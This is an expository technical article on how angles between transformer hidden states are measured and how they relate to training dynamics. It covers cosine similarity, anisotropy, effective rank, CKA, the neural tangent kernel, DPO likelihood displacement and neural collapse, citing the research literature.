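# Angles between hidden states in neural networks, and what they show about learning

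## Hidden states and how the angles between them are measured

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next token in a text from the tokens before it. A token can be a word, part of a word, or a punctuation mark. Nearly all such models are transformers, in which each token has a long list of numbers called its hidden state. A list of *d* numbers can be treated as an arrow in *d*-dimensional space, so any two hidden states have an angle between them.

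Researchers have measured these angles for years and found that the hidden states of a trained model tend to point in similar directions, that this pattern shifts during training, and that further training on a new task turns the states by an amount anyone can compute from copies of the model saved before and after. The measurements need only one pass of some text through the network and no labelled data, so angles are a convenient place to look for an explanation of how a model learns. A change in angle could be part of the mechanism of learning, a by-product of it, or an effect of the training settings or the measurement method. Telling these apart requires careful definitions, because researchers use "cosine similarity" for several quantities that can change independently.

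### From tokens to hidden states

The example here is Gemma 3 1B, a small open model from Google with 26 layers and hidden states of *d* = 1152 numbers. Chopra (2026) compared this model before and after further training in *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*.

The model first looks up the current token's vector in an embedding matrix, which holds one vector for every token in the vocabulary. This vector is the token's first hidden state, *h*₀. Layer 1 turns *h*₀ into *h*₁, layer 2 turns *h*₁ into *h*₂, and so on. Each layer has an attention block, which brings in information from the hidden states of earlier tokens, followed by an MLP block, a small feed-forward network that processes each token separately. After the last layer, the model normalises the hidden state and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix, which gives a score for every token in the vocabulary. The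 softmax function then converts these scores into probabilities for the next token.

What matters for angles is that the blocks add. A block computes a vector from the current state and adds it to that state:

*h*ₗ = *h*ₗ₋₁ + (what layer *l* contributes)

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream. At any depth, it equals the original embedding plus the outputs of all the layers so far. Each layer's output stays in the sum unless a later layer cancels it.

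A hidden state usually resembles the state one layer earlier. In *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar*, Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues (2026) measured the angle between the hidden states at neighbouring layers in Pythia-410m, one of a family of open research models. The first and last layers turn the state by nearly 90 degrees. Most layers in between turn it by similar, much smaller angles. Liu and colleagues use 0.45 radians (26 degrees) as a reference value for these angles. In deeper models of the same family, each middle layer turns the state by less.

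Another consequence, Elhage and colleagues point out, is that the residual stream has no privileged set of axes. If one rotated the whole space, and every weight matrix that touches it to match, the model would behave exactly as before. (They leave normalisation out of their framework because, they argue, most of it can be folded into the neighbouring weights.) An individual number in a hidden state therefore has no guaranteed meaning of its own. Rotation preserves lengths and angles, which is a good reason to study them instead.

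### Why direction matters more than length

Hidden states get longer as layers add to the stream. In *Geometric Interpretation of Layer Normalization and a Comparative Analysis with RMSNorm*, Gupta, Ozdemir and Anumanchipalli (2024) passed a million Wikipedia tokens through seven models and found this growth in all of them, and it was extreme in some. Transformers control this growth by normalising the state before each block uses it.

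There are two common recipes. LayerNorm, as Gupta and colleagues describe it geometrically, removes the part of the vector that lies along (1, 1, …, 1), rescales what remains to length 1, and multiplies by √*d*. RMSNorm, which the Llama models use, skips the removal:

RMSNorm(*h*) = √*d* · *h* / ‖*h*‖

where ‖*h*‖ is the length of *h*. Put 2*h* in place of *h* and the result is the same. In Gemma's 1152 dimensions every state comes out with length √1152, about 34, however long it was. A learned step then multiplies each coordinate by its own factor.

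Two states that differ only in length therefore give the next block the same input. Liu and colleagues conclude that angular changes "capture the essential dynamics". Wang, Ke and colleagues (2025) go further in *Angles Don't Lie*, arguing that the lengths cannot convey useful information because each layer normalises them.

A hidden state's length still affects how far a layer turns it, because the block receives a normalised copy but adds its output to the original. Suppose a layer adds a vector of length 10 at right angles to the current state. If the state has length 20, it turns by 27 degrees; if it has length 100, it turns by only 6. The learned factors in normalisation also change angles, because they stretch some coordinates more than others. Gupta and colleagues found that normalisation turns the hidden states noticeably at every layer. A cosine computed on the residual stream therefore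 differs from one computed after normalisation, and it is worth checking which one a paper reports.

### The stages of training

In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token in a large body of text. OLMo-2 7B, an open model from the research institute AI2, was trained on about four trillion tokens. Developers save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, during training. A few groups publish theirs, so researchers can track how the geometry of the hidden states changes as the model learns.

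Fine-tuning is any further training of a pretrained model. Three kinds come up repeatedly, all of them among the methods that Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, compare:

- Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) uses example answers. Training raises the probability that the model gives to each example answer after its prompt.
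- Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses pairs of answers to the same prompt, one preferred over the other. For each answer it takes the ratio between the probability under the current model and the probability under a fixed reference model, and training pushes the ratio for the preferred answer above the ratio for the rejected one.
- Reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR) has the model write its own answers. A check, such as a known result in mathematics or a set of software tests, decides which answers earn a reward, and training makes those more likely.

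With SFT and DPO the training texts exist beforehand. With RLVR they come from the model as it currently is.

### Cosine similarity and what counts as large

The cosine similarity of two vectors is their inner product divided by both lengths:

cos θ = (*u* · *v*) / (‖*u*‖ ‖*v*‖)

The cosine of the angle between two vectors is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at a right angle and −1 when they point in opposite directions. Randomly chosen vectors can meet at any angle in two or three dimensions, but in a thousand dimensions nearly all of them are close to perpendicular. If one unit vector lies along the first axis, its cosine with a random unit vector is the random vector's first coordinate. The squares of the *d* coordinates add up to 1, and all the coordinates have the same distribution, so each square averages 1/*d*. The cosine therefore has mean 0 and standard deviation 1/√*d*.

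For *d* = 1152, the standard deviation of the cosine is about 0.03, and about 95% of random pairs lie within 3.4 degrees of a right angle. A cosine of 0.3 is therefore about ten standard deviations from zero. But this comparison assumes that all directions are equally likely, and the hidden states of trained models share a common direction. For most questions, the average cosine between unrelated tokens in the same model is a better baseline.

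Cosines near 1 make changes look smaller than they are. If two vectors have equal length, the distance between their tips is √(2(1 − cos θ)) times that length.

| Cosine | Angle | Distance between tips |
|---|---|---|
| 0.999 | 2.6° | 4% of the length |
| 0.99 | 8.1° | 14% |
| 0.98 | 11.5° | 20% |
| 0.96 | 16.3° | 28% |
| 0.90 | 25.8° | 45% |
| 0.50 | 60° | 100% |
| 0 | 90° | 141% |

The table includes a row for 0.96 because that is the lowest average cosine similarity Chopra recorded between Gemma's hidden states before and after SFT. This value is close to 1, but it corresponds to a displacement of more than a quarter of the vector's length, and later layers may respond to quite small components. Neither the cosine nor the size of the displacement settles whether the change matters to the model's behaviour.

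Averaging also hides how the turning is distributed across tokens. A mean cosine of 0.96 can come from every token turning by 16 degrees, or from 95% of the tokens not turning at all while the other 5% turn by 78 degrees (a cosine of 0.2).

### Four comparisons under one name

**Different tokens in one prompt.** Wang and colleagues call this angle concentration. They split a prompt into an opening that is the same for every example (the system prompt and some worked examples, *n* tokens) and the question itself (the remaining *m* − *n* tokens). One score averages the cosine over all pairs of question tokens, the other over all pairs of a question token and an opening token, both at the final layer:

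*C*_intra = 1/(*m* − *n*)² · Σᵢ Σⱼ cos θᵢⱼ, with *i* and *j* both in the question

*C*_inter = 1/((*m* − *n*)*n*) · Σᵢ Σⱼ cos θᵢⱼ, with *i* in the question and *j* in the opening

The formula for *C*_intra includes each token's cosine with itself, which is always 1. These terms add 0.1 to the score of a 10-token question and 0.01 to that of a 100-token question, so they raise the scores of short questions slightly more, for reasons unrelated to the model.

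**Tokens from unrelated texts.** In *Anisotropy Is Inherent to Self-Attention in Transformers*, Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot (2024) draw pairs of hidden states at random from a whole corpus and average their cosines. An average well above 0 means that the states crowd into one part of the space, a property called anisotropy. Hidden states from the same prompt are affected by this crowding and also share a context. A high angle concentration within a prompt may therefore reflect that particular prompt, or only the anisotropy of the model.

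**The same token before and after training.** The change in a token's hidden state when the text stays fixed and the weights change is usually called representational drift. Chopra ran 100 held-out examples per task (13 for the smallest) through the original model and the partly trained one, took the cosine between the old and new states at each token position, and averaged over positions and then over examples. This comparison is meaningful only when the two networks share a set of axes, which a fine-tuned model inherits from the model it started from. Two networks trained from different random starting weights don't share axes, so their cosines could be near 0 even if one were an exact rotated copy of the other.

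An angle can be measured between a hidden state and a fixed direction, such as a row of the unembedding matrix or a direction that researchers have linked to some behaviour. With an unembedding row, the inner product is the score for one vocabulary token. Gupta and colleagues used the vector (1, 1, …, 1) and found that hidden states were on average perpendicular to it, even in models trained with RMSNorm, which does not remove the component along this vector.

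These quantities can change independently. If fine-tuning applied the same rotation to every hidden state, turning each by 60 degrees, the before-and-after cosine would fall to 0.5, but angle concentration and anisotropy would not change. In another case, two states are perpendicular and have length 1, and training adds the same vector to both, of length 0.3 and perpendicular to each. Each state then has a cosine of 0.96 with its original value, but the cosine between the two rises from 0 to 0.08, nearly three standard deviations of the random baseline. Someone who measured only drift would report near-perfect stability and miss the new common direction, which comparing pairs of tokens would reveal.

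### What an average cosine leaves out

The average cosine within a set of states is the squared length of their mean vector after each state is scaled to length 1, if the average includes each state's pairing with itself. It measures how much the states point in a common direction, but not how they spread out around that direction. For example, the average cosine is practically 0 for a thousand states that each lie along a different axis, and also for a thousand states that lie on a single line, half of them pointing each way. The first set fills a thousand dimensions and the second fills one.

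The covariance spectrum shows the difference. Li and colleagues ran 15,000 texts through each checkpoint, kept the last token's final-layer state from every text, and stacked these states into a matrix *F* with one row per text. They then subtracted the mean state from each row and divided *F*ᵀ*F* by the number of texts to get the covariance matrix. The spectrum is the list of this matrix's eigenvalues, λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ …, which are the variances of the states along perpendicular axes, largest first.

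Effective rank condenses the spectrum into one number. In 2007 Roy and Vetterli, in *The Effective Rank*, proposed it as a smooth version of the ordinary rank of a matrix, which counts a direction fully even if almost nothing lies along it. Divide each value in the spectrum by the total to get shares *p*ᵢ, compute the entropy of the shares, and take the exponential:

effective rank = exp(−Σ *p*ᵢ ln *p*ᵢ)

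If four directions each hold 0.25 of the variance, the entropy is ln 4 and the effective rank is 4. If one direction holds 0.7 of the variance and the other three hold 0.1 each, the entropy is 0.7 × 0.357 + 3 × 0.1 × 2.303 = 0.94, and the effective rank is exp(0.94), or 2.56. The ordinary rank is 4 in both cases. Roy and Vetterli proved that the effective rank lies between 1 and the ordinary rank.

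Neural network researchers often call the measure RankMe, after *RankMe* (Garrido, Balestriero and colleagues, 2022), which used it to judge image models without labelled data. Garrido and colleagues take the shares from the singular values of the data matrix, while Li and colleagues take them from the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix, which are proportional to the squares of the singular values once the data are centred. Squaring exaggerates the differences between directions. For the uneven spectrum above, the eigenvalue version gives 2.56 and the singular-value version 3.58. Garrido and colleagues' formula also does not subtract the mean, so a strong shared component enters it as one dominant direction. Numbers from the two versions are therefore not comparable. Garrido and colleagues advise using the measure only to compare runs of the same method, since rank is not the only thing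 that affects performance.

In *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models* (2026), Kulkarni, Springer and colleagues apply the singular-value formula to the unembedding matrix instead of to hidden states. They divide the result by its largest possible value, so that it runs from 0 to 1, and find that it depends heavily on settings such as batch size.

The spectral decay exponent, αReQ, measures how quickly the eigenvalues fall from largest to smallest. Agrawal, Mondal and colleagues (2022), in *α-ReQ*, observed that the eigenvalues of image networks roughly follow a power law, with λᵢ proportional to *i*^(−α). They plot the eigenvalues against their position in the list, with logarithmic scales on both axes, and fit a straight line, whose slope gives α. The larger α is, the more the variance is concentrated in a few directions. With 1152 dimensions, the top ten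 directions hold 38% of the variance when α = 1 and 94% when α = 2. Unlike effective rank, which can never exceed *d*, the exponent does not depend on the width of the model, but it is only meaningful when a power law describes the eigenvalues fairly well.

Centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares two whole sets of states, for example from two checkpoints or two different models. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues, 2019) introduced it for neural networks, with the idea of comparing relations between examples instead of the states themselves. Both networks process the same *n* examples, and their states are collected in matrices *X* and *Y*, one row per example. The *n* × *n* table *K* = *XX*ᵀ then contains the inner product of every pair of examples in the first network, and *L* = *YY*ᵀ is the same table for the second. To compute CKA,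 *RL's Razor* (2025), a paper on forgetting in reinforcement learning, centres both tables to remove the effect of the mean, multiplies them entry by entry, adds up the products, and divides by the product of their norms. The survey *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025) describes the result as the cosine of the angle between the two centred tables, and it ranges from 0 to 1.

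Rotating all the states of one network, or multiplying them all by the same number, leaves CKA unchanged. It can therefore compare networks that share no axes, and even networks of different widths, where a before-and-after cosine would be meaningless or undefined. However, it does not detect a rotation that would show up as drift. The table shows the effects of four simple changes to a set of hidden states, using Li and colleagues' centred version of RankMe.

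| Change to the hidden states | Same-token cosine, before and after | Average cosine between tokens | RankMe | CKA, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All double in length | 1 | unchanged | unchanged | 1 |
| All turn by one 60° rotation | 0.5 | unchanged | unchanged | 1 |
| The same vector is added to all | below 1 | changes | unchanged | 1 |
| Spread shrinks except along the strongest axes | below 1 | may rise, fall or stay | falls | below 1 |

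### Probes and sparse autoencoders

All these measures describe shape and ignore content. Two further tools connect directions with meaning.

A linear probe is a simple classifier that predicts a label from a network's hidden states. The researcher freezes the network, collects its hidden states for labelled examples, and trains a single linear layer on them. High accuracy shows that the states contain the information in a form a linear layer can read, but it doesn't show that the network itself uses that information.

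A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separate network that rewrites a hidden state as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. The dictionaries that Chopra used for Gemma hold between 16,384 and 262,144 directions, for hidden states of 1,152 numbers. An encoder computes a strength for every direction in the dictionary and sets any strength below a learned threshold to zero. A decoder then multiplies each remaining direction by its strength and adds up the results. Training rewards accurate reconstruction with few active directions, and people can often name what a direction responds to, such as program code or phrases of refusal.

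An SAE's encoder takes the inner product of the hidden state with vectors for thousands of fixed directions, then sets any strength below its threshold to zero. If a direction's strength is just above the threshold, a slight rotation of the state can make that direction inactive. Two hidden states with a cosine close to 1 can therefore have noticeably different lists of active directions.

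## Theory: how angles between hidden states affect what a training step does

A training step moves a network's weights against the gradient, the direction in which the loss rises fastest. Hidden states are factors in the gradient, so the angles between them affect training. But every inner product between two hidden states is multiplied by an inner product between two error signals, so both are needed to infer how the angles affect learning.

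### The gradient of one layer

Most of a transformer's weights sit in linear layers, which multiply each token's vector by a matrix *W*. Let *x*ᵢ be the vector that enters the layer at token *i*, and let *g*ᵢ be the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's output at that token. Token *i* then adds the outer product of *x*ᵢ and *g*ᵢ, a matrix of the same shape as *W*, to the gradient:

∇*W* = Σᵢ *x*ᵢ*g*ᵢᵀ

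To get the squared length of this matrix (its squared Frobenius norm, the sum of its squared entries), take its inner product with itself. The inner product of two outer products splits into two ordinary ones, so

‖∇*W*‖² = Σᵢ Σⱼ (*x*ᵢ · *x*ⱼ)(*g*ᵢ · *g*ⱼ)

Wang and colleagues derive this identity and write *x*ᵢ · *x*ⱼ as the product of the two vectors' lengths and cos θᵢⱼ. They infer that the gradient is larger when the angles between tokens are more concentrated, and they base a method for choosing training examples on this relationship.

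The identity holds for any linear layer. The inference needs an extra assumption about the *g* terms, as two tokens are enough to show. If *x*₁, *x*₂, *g*₁ and *g*₂ all have length 1, then

‖∇*W*‖² = 2 + 2 cos θ (*g*₁ · *g*₂)

| Error signals | General formula | θ = 90° | θ = 60° | θ = 0° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same direction | 2 + 2 cos θ | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Orthogonal | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Opposite directions | 2 − 2 cos θ | 2 | 1 | 0 |

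Opposite error signals are ordinary in a language model. Suppose two tokens have nearly the same hidden state, and the model assigns "cat" and "dog" a probability of 0.5 each after both of them. The text continues with "cat" after one token and "dog" after the other. The two error signals at the unembedding matrix are then exactly opposite, and the closer the hidden states are, the more the two updates cancel. If the states are identical, the two gradients sum to zero because an even split is already the best available prediction. Reinforcement learning can also produce opposite error signals, since a negative reward flips the sign of the error signal at every token of an answer.

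With more tokens, the *g* terms matter even more. For 100 tokens with vectors of length 1 and a cosine of *c* between every pair of states, the squared norm is 100 + 9900*c* if all the error signals agree. Raising *c* from 0.5 to 0.6 then increases it from 5,050 to 6,040. If the error signals are all orthogonal to one another, the squared norm is 100 for any *c*.

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the gradient also depends on the loss. They argue that losses are fairly uniform across examples early in training, so the angles determine which examples get strong gradients. But equal losses are little evidence of whether the error signals within an example point the same way.

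The identity also doesn't match the measured quantity, which is the concentration of the prompt's tokens at the output of the final layer. In reinforcement learning, the loss comes from the tokens of the answer. The prompt's final-layer states don't affect this loss, except for the state of the last token, which predicts the first token of the answer. For all other prompt tokens, *g* is zero at that layer's output, so their cosines drop out of the sum. The measured angles could still be a good proxy for angles in earlier layers, where prompt tokens do receive gradients through attention, but this needs to be tested empirically because it doesn't follow from the identity.

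Whether a larger gradient means more learning depends on the optimiser. Under plain gradient descent with learning rate η, one small step lowers the loss on the example by about η times the squared norm of the full gradient. Language models are usually trained with Adam, an optimiser that divides a running average of each weight's gradient by the square root of a running average of the squared gradient. If every gradient became ten times larger, Adam would take practically the same steps. Within a batch, an example with a large gradient still has more influence on the direction of the combined update, so under Adam the norm affects which examples dominate more than how far the weights move.

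### How a step on one example changes another

A model that learned each example in isolation would be a lookup table, so the more interesting effect of a training step is on texts outside it. The unembedding matrix gives the simplest case. Let *h* be the final hidden state on a training example, *p* the model's probabilities for the next token, and *e*_y a list with 1 at the correct token *y* and 0 everywhere else. With the usual loss, −ln *p*(*y*), the error signal at the scores is *p* − *e*_y. One step changes the matrix by −η(*p* − *e*_y)*h*ᵀ. On another example, with hidden state *h*′, the scores therefore change by

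Δ*z*′ = −η (*h* · *h*′)(*p* − *e*_y)

If the model gave the correct token a probability of 0.2 on the training example, that token's score on the other example rises by 0.8η(*h* · *h*′), and the scores of all other tokens fall in proportion to their probabilities on the training example. These changes don't depend on the other example's correct token. On the training example itself, the correct token's score rises by 0.8η(*h* · *h*). So if the two states have equal length, scores on the other example change by cos θ times as much as on the training example, which means they don't change at all when the states are at a right angle.

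In trained models this fraction is often large. *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models* (Tomihari, 2026) reports a mean cosine between final hidden states from different examples of 0.61 in Pythia-2.8B and 0.66 in Qwen2.5-3B. The lowest values were 0.25 and 0.04, so every measured pair had a positive cosine. Tomihari proves that when all the inner products are positive, this part of the update boosts a rewarded token more than any other token in every context, including those where it doesn't fit. Tomihari argues that because the model samples tokens it already gives high probability, rewarding them makes it more confident overall and its answers less varied.

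In Tomihari's experiment with Pythia-2.8B, the entropy of the answer's first token fell steadily during reinforcement learning. This agrees with the argument but is weak evidence, because rewarding a model's own likely answers could sharpen its predictions even without shared directions. When Tomihari trained only the unembedding matrix, the reward hardly improved. This result is more relevant to the formula, because the hidden states stay fixed and the formula therefore describes the whole update. An update that pushes so many contexts the same way seems to teach the model little.

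### The neural tangent kernel

Normally all the layers change at once. To a first approximation, the scores on the other example then change by

Δ*z*′ ≈ −η *K* (*p* − *e*_y)

where *K* is a table with one row and one column for every token in the vocabulary. Each entry is the inner product of two gradients over all the weights of the network: that of one token's score on the other example, and that of one token's score on the training example. This table is the neural tangent kernel, which Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler introduced in 2018. In the limit of infinitely wide networks it stays constant throughout training. In real networks it changes, and researchers call its value at the current weights the empirical kernel.

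Tomihari, following earlier work with Sato, splits the kernel in two:

*K* = (*h* · *h*′) *I* + *W* *J*′*J*ᵀ *W*ᵀ

*I* is the identity matrix, and *J* and *J*′ hold the derivatives of the two hidden states with respect to all weights below the unembedding matrix. The part with *h* · *h*′ is the effect derived above. Angles also come back inside the other part, layer by layer. For any linear layer, the inner product of the gradients from two texts is

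Σᵢ Σⱼ (*x*ᵢ · *x*′ⱼ)(*g*ᵢ · *g*′ⱼ)

with *i* running over the tokens of one text and *j* over those of the other. The squared gradient norm is the special case in which both texts are the same. Angles at every layer thus help to decide how far learning carries over between texts, but two texts with nearly parallel states may still leave each other alone if their *g* vectors are orthogonal.

Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, use the kernel to describe several kinds of fine-tuning in one formula. After a step on one example, the log-probabilities on another change by approximately

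Δ log π ≈ −η *A* *K* *G*

*G* is the error signal, which is *p* − *e*_y in supervised fine-tuning. *K* transfers it to the other example, and *A* converts changes in scores into changes in log-probabilities. DPO has two error signals, one that pushes the preferred answer up and one that pushes the rejected answer down, each with its own kernel. To analyze many steps in a row, Ren and Sutherland assume that one example's relative influence on the others stays fairly stable during training.

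Ren and Sutherland fine-tuned Pythia and Qwen1.5 models on 5,000 examples and tracked the probability the models assigned to various answers to 500 of the prompts, including answers not in the training data. During supervised fine-tuning, rephrasings of the trained answer became more likely at first and then less likely. Scrambled versions of it became less likely from the start. Correct answers to other training questions kept becoming more likely. Ren and Sutherland suggest this as one source of hallucination, because the model may answer one question with material it learned for another.

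We would expect this pattern if the kernel is large between similar texts. It is less clear what the pattern implies about angles, which Ren and Sutherland didn't measure. Computing the full kernel of a language model took too much computation, so they estimated a lower bound on its size from the observed changes in probability. This estimate can show whether influence is stable over time, and it mostly was. But the estimate is not an independent measure of similarity, so it could not have predicted the influence beforehand.

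### Why DPO can make the preferred answer less likely

Hidden states do allow a prediction for DPO. The loss falls as the preferred answer becomes more likely relative to the rejected one, which can happen even while both become less likely. *Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) uses the term likelihood displacement for cases where the preferred answer loses probability although the loss goes down. The lost probability moves to other answers, which may be much worse.

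The effect appeared in experiments with one prompt and one-token answers. When OLMo-1B was trained to prefer "No" to "Never", the largest drop in the probability of "No", averaged over runs, was from 0.85 to 0.01, and "Yes" was among the tokens that gained the most probability. When Llama-3-8B was trained to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03, but the gains went largely to variants of "Yes".

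When answers are one token long, the preferred and rejected answers follow the same prompt and share one hidden state, so the relevant angles are those between rows of the unembedding matrix. DPO moves the hidden state along the preferred token's row minus the rejected token's row. Suppose "No" is preferred to "Never", and the rows are (1, 0) for "No", (1.2, 0.5) for "Never" and (−1, 0) for "Yes", with the first coordinate representing negation. The difference is (−0.2, −0.5). Adding it to the hidden state changes the score of "Never" by −0.49, that of "No" by −0.2 and that of "Yes" by +0.2. This widens the gap between "No" and "Never" as intended, but only the score of "Yes" rises. The same training step also changes the unembedding matrix in a way that favours "No", and displacement happens when this change is too small to compensate.

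Longer answers bring in the angles between hidden states. For their theorem, Razin and colleagues treat every hidden state as a freely adjustable vector and let the learning rate shrink to zero. They consider one training pair and write *h*⁺ₖ and *h*⁻ₖ for the states from which the model predicts token *k* of the preferred and the rejected answer. Apart from the effect of the unembedding rows, the log-probability of the preferred answer is pushed down more, the larger this quantity is:

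Σₖ Σₗ α⁻ₖₗ (*h*⁺ₖ · *h*⁻ₗ) − Σₖ Σₗ α⁺ₖₗ (*h*⁺ₖ · *h*⁺ₗ)

Each α is the inner product of the prediction errors at the two positions and lies between −2 and 2. So this is again a sum of hidden-state products times error-signal products, now across two answers. Setting every α to 1 gives the centred hidden embedding similarity, or CHES:

CHES = (Σₖ *h*⁺ₖ) · (Σₗ *h*⁻ₗ) − ‖Σₖ *h*⁺ₖ‖²

That simplification resembles the gradient-norm inference's assumption that the error signals broadly agree. When Razin and colleagues checked the simplification across three models and two datasets, about 69% of the coefficients were positive on average, which supports it only partially. Only experiments can show whether the score works anyway.

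They ranked the pairs in UltraFeedback, a dataset of compared answers, by CHES and took five subsets of 512 pairs each, from the lowest scores to the highest. They then ran DPO on each subset separately. With every step up in score, the change in the preferred answers' probability got worse, going from a gain on the low-scoring subsets to a loss on the high-scoring ones. The edit distance between the answers did not predict this displacement. Neither did the inner product of their last hidden states, although it also measures the similarity of hidden states. CHES, which did predict displacement, is a particular sum over all positions, derived from the loss.

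CHES also depends on the lengths of the answers, as well as on angles. In Llama-3-8B, more than 99% of the inner products between states of the two answers are positive, so a longer rejected answer adds positive terms and raises the score. If all states were the same unit vector, a preferred answer of 10 tokens and a rejected one of 20 would score 200 − 100 = 100. With the lengths swapped, the score would be 200 − 400 = −200. The UltraFeedback result therefore reflects answer length as well as similarity.

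Razin and colleagues tested a length-corrected version of the score in a safety experiment. They had Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct each write two answers to unsafe prompts, labelled refusals as preferred, and trained the models on the pairs with DPO. For over 70% of the prompts, both answers were refusals. The training was meant to strengthen refusal, but on the training prompts Gemma's refusal rate fell from 80.5% to 54.8% and Llama's from 74.4% to 33.4%. Training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest corrected scores raised the refusal rates instead, and by more than adding an SFT term to the loss did.

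The kept portion has fewer than twenty pairs, so training on it also involves far fewer updates. That might explain why refusals didn't collapse, but it hardly explains why they increased. Filtering also changes the texts along with the angles, which is a harder problem for a geometric explanation. Pairs tend to score high when both answers refuse or both comply, and low when one refuses and the other complies. The experiment shows that the score can be used to find the harmful pairs, but not whether similar hidden states cause the damage themselves or just occur with answers that offer too little contrast to learn from.

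### The squeezing effect and later work

Ren and Sutherland explain the same decline differently. Pushing down a rejected token moves the scores in the direction *p* − *e*_y, where *y* is now the rejected token. Every other token's score rises in proportion to its current probability, so the most likely token gains most. If the rejected token was already unlikely, nearly every token except the most likely one loses probability. They call this the squeezing effect. In their DPO runs, the log-probability of the answer built from the model's most likely tokens rose from −113 to −63 within eight epochs, while all the other answers they tracked became less likely.

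Razin and colleagues argue that this explanation is incomplete, as the one-token case shows. DPO also pushes the preferred token up. If the hidden state is fixed and only the unembedding matrix changes, the *p* terms cancel and the two pushes add up to *e*⁺ − *e*⁻, which has 1 at the preferred token and −1 at the rejected one. The preferred token's score rises, the rejected token's falls, and no other score changes, so the preferred token cannot lose probability. In longer answers, the two pushes come from different contexts, with different probabilities and hidden states, so the *p* terms no longer cancel exactly.

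In the published version of their paper, Ren and Sutherland reply that the two accounts are compatible but that how they relate needs more detailed analysis. Their own remedy, which follows from squeezing, is to train on both the preferred and the rejected answers during SFT, so that the rejected ones are no longer improbable when DPO starts. The resulting model was slightly worse than the baseline before DPO. After four epochs of DPO, it won 69% of comparisons with ChatGPT as the judge and 60% with Claude. This supports their account of DPO but isn't specific evidence about angles, since the extra SFT changes both the probabilities and the hidden states.

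Later papers have mostly extended the part of the theory about the error signal. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), on models that process images as well as text, traces squeezing to rejected answers that are too easy. The loss on a pair with such an answer is already small, but the gradient from the rejected answer can remain disproportionately large. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) applies the framework to GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm in which the training answers change with every update. It derives a score for each token that can flag harmful ones before the update, using the same simplifying assumption as Razin and colleagues, that hidden states can be adjusted freely. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) applies Ren and Sutherland's formula to over-refusal, in which models refuse harmless requests, and simplifies the analysis by considering only the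 first token of the answer.

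## Theory: the angles towards which training drives a network

Angles between hidden states affect each training step, which in turn changes the angles. In a few simplified settings, researchers can work out which angles this process leads to. In the best-known results, the angles between an image classifier's hidden states approach fixed values if training goes on long enough. Large language models don't meet most of the assumptions behind these results, so it matters which conclusions still hold for them.

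### Neural collapse

Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, trained image classifiers long past the point where they sorted practically every training image correctly. The loss can still fall after that, for example when the probability of the right class rises from 0.99 to 0.999. During this late phase, the hidden states of the last layer settled into a regular pattern, which they named neural collapse:

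- The states of all images in one class converge on their mean. A thousand pictures of cats end up with practically the same hidden state.
- If the average of all the class means is subtracted from each one, these centred means approach equal lengths and equal pairwise angles, with a cosine of −1/(*C* − 1) for *C* classes.
- The classifier's weight vectors, one for each class, line up with the centred class means.
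- As a result, the classifier picks the class whose mean is nearest to the hidden state.

The value of the cosine comes from the centring. Centred means add up to zero, so the squared length of their sum is also zero. If each mean has length *r* and each pair has cosine *c*, then

*C* *r*² + *C*(*C* − 1) *r*² *c* = 0

and therefore *c* = −1/(*C* − 1). For three classes this is −1/2, or 120 degrees, like three evenly spaced spokes of a wheel. For ten classes it is −1/9, or about 96 degrees, and for a thousand it is barely more than a right angle. No arrangement can put all pairs further apart than this at once.

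The average cosine alone cannot show that a network has collapsed. Abrahao (2026) points out in *Neural Collapse Is Forbidden* that any *C* centred vectors of equal length have an average pairwise cosine of −1/(*C* − 1), whether or not a network has learned anything. For example, four such vectors can point north, east, south and west. Two pairs then have a cosine of −1 and four pairs have a cosine of 0, so the average is −1/3, the same as under collapse with *C* = 4, though the angles are far from equal. Showing collapse therefore also requires showing that the spread of the cosines shrinks. Papyan and colleagues checked this, but Abrahao had to withdraw some earlier claims that rested on the average alone.

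The original evidence for the collapse covers a broad range of image classifiers. Papyan and colleagues trained 480 models from three families of architecture on seven datasets, with the same number of images in each class and 300 to 350 passes through the data. As the collapse progressed, accuracy on new images and resistance to adversarial noise improved. Longer training could have caused both the collapse and these improvements, so the results don't establish that the angles caused the improvements.

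### Why collapse minimises the loss

*Neural collapse with unconstrained features* (Mixon, Parshall and Pi, 2020) gives the usual explanation. Its model leaves out the images and every layer except the classifier, and treats each last-layer state as a vector that training can move freely. All states of one class share the classifier and the correct answer, so the same position is best for all of them, and they end up there. If every class has the same number of examples, there is also no reason to separate one pair of classes more than another, which makes equal angles plausible. Later papers proved that the collapsed pattern is optimal in this model.

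The simple model treats hidden states as free, but real ones depend on the input and on weights that the whole dataset shares. *Neural Collapse is Globally Optimal in Deep Regularized ResNets and Transformers* (Súkeník, Lampert and Mondelli, 2025) justifies the simplification for very deep networks whose layers add to a running sum, as in a transformer. Moving the hidden states normally increases the penalty from weight decay, which is based on the squared size of the weights, but this penalty can shrink with depth. For example, suppose a network has to multiply a number by *e*^*a*, and each of its *L* layers adds *a*/*L* times the current value. The total penalty is *L* × (*a*/*L*)² = *a*²/*L*, which approaches zero as the network gets deeper. A deep enough network can therefore put its hidden states almost anywhere with almost no penalty, as the simple model assumes.

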